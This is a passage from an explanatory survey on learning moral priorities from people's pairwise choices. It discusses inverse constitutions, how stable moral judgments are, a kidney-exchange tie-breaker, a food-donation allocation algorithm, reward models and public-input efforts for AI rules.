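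In the interviews, participants also described habits that the fitted model can't express, because it edits each patient's features separately. Several participants ignored a feature when the two patients were close on it. One set aside a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by life expectancy. Whether a value is "close" depends on the other patient, so a score based on one patient alone can't capture this habit. It is much like the similarity heuristic that produced cycles in the health-care experiment.

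Counting advantages has the same problem. Suppose life expectancy, waiting time and dependants rank three patients as Ana, Carl and Dina ranked the rescue programmes. Someone who picks the patient with more advantages in each pair will then produce the same cycle as that majority did. Four participants gave patients points of some kind, although at least one also gave more weight to the features that mattered most.

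When the interviewers described several strategies, many participants said that weighing features best matched their own approach, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. People's accounts of their decisions may also be tidier than the decisions were. The accounts are most useful as a source of rules to test. A fitted model can show which rules are compatible with a person's choices if the survey includes cases where the rules differ.

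### Drafting principles in words

A curve for each feature is still hard to debate in public. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) sets out a way to get from comparisons to sentences. A constitution, in this context, is a list of written principles that a language model follows when it chooses between two options. The usual process starts with the principles and produces choices. The inverse problem is to start with people's choices and find a short list of principles that would reproduce them:

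$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c,$$

where $p_o$ are the original choices and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that language model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

A language model first generates principles that might explain the comparisons. The program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group. It then tests these against the data and discards those that fit poorly. For the rescue programmes, the result might be "prefer the programme that prevents deaths" and "when deaths are equal, help more people".

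A constitution can reach high agreement with people's choices while explaining little about them, because the language model that applies it may make many of the same choices without it. If the model would match 80% of people's choices with no principles, a constitution that reaches 85% has explained little. A vague principle such as "choose the fairer option" may score well only because the model's judgments of fairness already match people's. Researchers should therefore report the agreement without any principles, and check whether people or a different language model would make the same choices using the constitution.

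The candidate principles also limit what the method can find. If the language model never generates the rule that children are less to blame for jaywalking, testing cannot select it. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) try to widen the search in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*. They have a language model compare two items at a time and write a free-form description of how they differ. They then group these descriptions into shared features and use a statistical model to score every item on every feature.

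Their model assumes that the more two items differ on a feature, the more likely the explanation is to mention it. If the explanation doesn't mention a feature, the model therefore treats that as evidence that the items differ little on it. When the explanation does mention a feature, a Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that each item comes out ahead on it, with a correction for a tendency to favour whichever item comes first.

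The researchers tested the method on 200 artificial job applications in which they had planted 16 relevant features, such as years of experience. The method recovered all 16. Language models that read the whole collection, or a sample of it, missed some features and merged others. On debates from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, the method found features associated with persuasion and predicted success about as well as established methods.

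None of these data are moral judgments, and a language model made all the comparisons. The method finds how items differ, but a researcher would still need people's choices to learn which differences matter to them. It could be adapted to reasons people write themselves, like the criteria collected for Coval at OpenAI. But people leave out reasons that embarrass them or seem too obvious to mention, so a missing reason would be weaker evidence than the method assumes.

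### When two rules fit every answer

Even if a drafted principle reproduces every choice in a survey, a different principle may do so too. Some participants in the kidney interviews counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney. Others did so because they held patients responsible for their own illness. Both reasons lead to the same choices if the survey gives only the number of drinks a day.

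| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | "Choose whoever will look after the kidney" | "Choose whoever is less to blame" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | No drinks a day | Five a day | Patient 1 | Patient 1 |
| Asked | One a day | Four a day | Patient 1 | Patient 1 |
| Asked | Two a day | Six a day | Patient 1 | Patient 1 |
| New | Drank heavily until falling ill, then stopped | Fell ill from an inherited disease, drinks heavily now | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |

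No number of additional questions about drinks per day would distinguish the two rules, because past and present drinking never vary separately in those questions. Both rules also have an agreement score of 100%, and neither is noticeably simpler. Which one a researcher reports may therefore depend on which the language model generated first.

The same thing happens with numbers. If a survey only compares patients with no dependants to patients with one, the rules "each dependant counts" and "having any dependants counts" fit the answers equally well. Their predictions differ when the survey compares a patient with one dependant to a patient with four.

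The remedy is to keep several rules that fit the answers and look for a pair where they predict different choices. A language model that drafts principles could also draft rival principles and cases that distinguish them. In the kidney example, a researcher would ask the same people about the pair in the last row. If they all chose Patient 1, that would count against blame as their main reason. If they split, they had a moral disagreement that their unanimous answers to the first three questions did not reveal.

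## Testing a learned comparator and using it for decisions

After fitting a comparator to people's answers, researchers need to test it on answers they didn't use to fit it. No comparator will predict all of them, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again.

### How accurate a model can be

Suppose a person shown the same pair twice gives the same answer 80% of the time. If errors are independent, the earlier formula for how often repeated answers differ, $2e(1-e)$, gives an error rate $e$ of about 11%. The best possible model, which always predicts the person's usual choice, would then be right about 89% of the time.

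That calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that the person is certain about 60% of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. The person still repeats 80% of their answers, but the best possible model is now right only 80% of the time. In general, if errors are independent and the person repeats a share $r$ of their answers, the highest possible accuracy $c$ lies in the range

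$$r \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}.$$

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people stick to their choices between kidney patients. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, sometimes with the patients' sides swapped to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs that almost everyone agreed about, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested pairs.

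These percentages estimate the ceiling for each pair directly. They are slightly too high, because even someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would, on average, give their more common answer 59% of the time. On the most evenly contested pair, people gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Given how much people varied, two answers from the same person would match about 81% of the time. From that match rate, the simple calculation would have put the ceiling at 89%, three points too high, because some people waver much more than others.

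People were least consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste is probably not the main cause of the inconsistency. Inconsistency on close pairs is a problem for researchers because those pairs reveal the most about a person's weights.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. The models of different people used all of their sessions and so had far more data, which means the small gap doesn't show that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers. Models of artificial respondents who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on only 89% of pairs from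 one session to the next. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide, but noise around fixed weights could also produce it.

People also change their minds about single acts. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. On average, 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% across dilemmas.

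In a third session a week later, people who had changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again. We would expect the new answers to last if people had found good reasons to change their minds. Those who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Most of the instability therefore looks more like noise than moral learning, although some people may reconsider without noticing.

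### What a comparator should be tested on

The obvious way to test a learned comparator is to have it predict people's answers to new pairs. Overall accuracy can hide failures on contested pairs and on rare ones. Suppose 80% of the test pairs are easy and a model gets 99% of them right, but it only guesses on the rest, which are contested. Its overall accuracy is 89%, but it is no help with the decisions where an agency most needs it. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on contested pairs separately and compare it with how often people give the same answer when asked about those pairs again.

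Predicting judgments on new pairs with the same features is an easy test. A harder test leaves one kind of pair out of training, such as all those in which one patient has waited longer, and checks the comparator's predictions for them. Tests should also vary how people are asked for their judgments. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found across six studies with 719 people that which of two acts people judged more moral could reverse when the researchers asked in a different but equivalent way. A comparator that predicts only answers to forced choices may have learned something about forced choices as well as about people's values.

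Reversing the order of two options should not change which one a comparator ranks higher. A model that scores each option separately always passes this test, even if the people it learned from favoured the option on the left. The test is more informative when applied to respondents, or to language models that read both options together, like those Wasson and colleagues studied.

It also matters whether the same people see both versions. If 60% choose A when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, order affects at least 10% of people, but it could affect many more if some switch toward A and others away from it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar point about wording in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the same people different versions.

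Finally, researchers can show people the comparator they helped train and ask whether they approve of it. Someone may reject a model that predicts their answers well, either because it reproduces a habit they regret or because they think a policy should be based on different considerations than a single choice.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors. An algorithm decides who trades with whom, using priorities that a committee usually sets. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried learning the priorities from the public:

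1. They asked 100 people which features of a patient ought and ought not to count. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health.
2. They asked 289 other people to judge all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer.
3. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model. The weights ran from 1 for the young, healthy, light drinker to 0.003 for the old, heavy drinker who had had cancer.
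4. They had the algorithm find the largest possible number of transplants, then use the weights to choose among the solutions that achieved it.

The algorithm used the weights only to break ties, because no question had asked people to compare different numbers of patients. Using them more widely could have had terrible results. The second-ranked patient had a weight of 0.236, compared with 1 for the top-ranked patient, so an algorithm that maximized total weight would save one top-ranked patient over four second-ranked ones. Freedman and colleagues point out that the gap between these weights reflects how reliably people chose the top patient, and does not mean that saving that patient is four times as important.

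In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every type. With the learned weights, the overall rate was about the same, but the top-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones. Almost all the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own blood type or their donor's.

The researchers then replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. For breaking ties, the survey only needed to produce the right ranking, so the doubtful distances between scores did little harm. Those distances would matter more if the algorithm could give up one transplant to make another.

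Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. That would require finer categories, medical advice and the involvement of patients and doctors. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), reports that the respondents disagreed a great deal, so a single set of weights leaves out much of what they thought.

### Dividing donated food

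The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food and sends it to organisations such as food pantries. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the charity's staff, donors, recipients and volunteers to build an algorithm that recommends where each donation should go. This project went further than the kidney study in asking people to judge the models of their own views.

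Participants first answered 40 to 50 comparisons between possible recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and when they last received a donation. In a later session they wrote their own scoring rules. Many then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the models learned from their answers. Finally, the researchers showed each person both models without saying which was which, along with the cases where the two disagreed or where one had failed to predict the person's answer.

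Ten of the 15 people chose the model learned from their comparisons, and five chose their own rules. For the 14 people with complete data, the learned models predicted 83% of answers to 50 new pairs on average, and the written rules predicted 78%. The learned models' accuracy varied more, from 56% to 94%. Many people had trained their learned model last, which may have helped it match their current views.

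One recipient chose written rules that were right 76% of the time over a learned model that was right 90% of the time, because he did not trust his answers to the comparisons and thought policy should come from principles. Another participant noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing her rules that size should not matter. A model that reproduced her earlier answers would have preserved an inconsistency she had since corrected.

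Written rules have their own bias. A manager at the charity favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules, but considered practical matters such as travel time when she compared recipients. She eventually chose the learned model because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The two methods led her to think about different things, so neither was simply a more accurate measurement of the same values.

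The final algorithm ranked recipients with a weighted Borda count. Participants wanted the groups to have unequal influence, and gave staff 46% of the votes on average, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A human dispatcher would still choose from the algorithm's top twelve recommendations. The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had actually done:

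| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients who got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have reduced inequality even further, to 32. Much of the reduction in inequality may therefore have come from no longer relying on dispatchers, who tended to remember organisations they had used recently. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' values had an effect, because random choice would not have produced it. These results are simulated, and a dispatcher who could overrule the algorithm might have kept some of the old pattern.

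### Reward models and written rules

Language model developers rely on comparators much more heavily. They ask people, usually paid workers, to choose between responses to the same prompt, then usually fit a reward model to the choices with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The reward model computes a score from the text of the prompt and response, so it can score responses nobody has compared. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization instead trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

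A kidney algorithm only chooses among existing patients, but a language model can learn to write responses unlike any that people compared. If the reward model mistakenly gives a new kind of response a high score, training pushes the language model towards it, so accuracy on familiar pairs is not enough.

In the 2026 experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, reward models trained on other collections did somewhat worse than one trained on the collection the test pairs came from, but those pairs were not specifically about moral questions. A direct test for ethics would leave a whole subject, such as care for the dying, out of the training data and then compare the model's choices on that subject with people's.

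OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested a comparator built from the company's Model Spec, a set of written rules for how its language models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

The two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements mostly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. We can't judge whether 80% is good without knowing how often people would repeat their own rankings. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training so, as with a drafted constitution, we need to know how often the two agree without any written rules.

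OpenAI looked for changes to the rules that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In another, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The company adopted some proposals and postponed or rejected others, partly because of risks that no single conversation would reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation.

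This is a practical example of a priority about a whole policy that questions about single cases miss. The company did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals, so the rules did not have to pass the test that *WeBuildAI* set for its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the ways the company is still investing in public feedback.

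### Whether policy should follow preferences

A comparator could pass every predictive test and still be a bad guide to policy, because people's preferences can rest on prejudice or ignorance. For example, a car that followed the forced choices people made in the Moral Machine would favour women over men, a policy that almost everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey rejected when equal treatment was an option. Even a policy that people do endorse may be unfair to someone.

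One argument for public input is that someone has to set the priorities anyway. If the public isn't asked how to allocate kidneys, a committee usually decides, and its reasons are hard to inspect. At 412 Food Rescue, a fifth of the recipients had been getting 70% of the donations, which nobody had intended. The staff had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about travel time, but the volunteers' models showed that many did not. Comparisons can therefore correct mistakes about what people value, even if nobody treats the answers as binding.

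Participation also made people trust the charity more, though one volunteer trusted it less after learning that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most. *The Right to AI* (2025), which argues for public involvement, warns that people may tire of consultations that change nothing.

The objection is strongest when a preference would override someone's rights, and weakest when several options are already acceptable. Freedman and colleagues stayed closer to the second case by never letting the weights reduce the number of transplants, and by first asking people which features ought to count. But a majority can approve of using an unfair feature, so some limits on what a comparator may consider need a justification that does not depend on the survey.

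### Asking for values directly

Another response is to ask people what they care about instead of which outcome they prefer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that preferences depend on people's current understanding of their options, while values are closer to what they really care about. It defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing because paying attention to them is part of living well, not merely a means to something else.

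They tried this with 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A language model interviewed each person and summarised their value on a card. Someone who began with a slogan about abortion might end up with a card about helping a person make her own choice, or about helping her find someone more experienced to talk to.

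Participants then compared values in pairs. They read a story, written by a language model, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which gives a value more credit when arrows reach it from values that themselves rank highly.

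Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. In one example, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging if experience brings moral insight, but one example cannot show that the method generally finds such insight.

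The stories may have influenced the result, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. People might have accepted the reverse change if an equally persuasive story had supported it. Researchers could test this by writing stories for both directions, much as they reverse the order of two options to check whether order affects the choice.

The researchers also report that values carried over to new situations. When people chose which values would be wise for their own request, they picked values from other requests about as often as values from the same request (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). But the program had selected values similar to the one each person had already expressed, which made those from other requests more likely to fit. Agreeing that a value is relevant is also easier than agreeing on which response it supports. Two people could both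 endorse "help her make her own choice" and still disagree about whether the chatbot should mention adoption.

Klingefjord and colleagues have not yet trained a language model on the graph, which they leave to future work, so their evidence is more about whether people approve of the values than about the decisions that would follow from them. A fuller test would train one model on people's values and another on their comparisons, then have the same people judge both models' responses, including responses to requests that neither method had covered.
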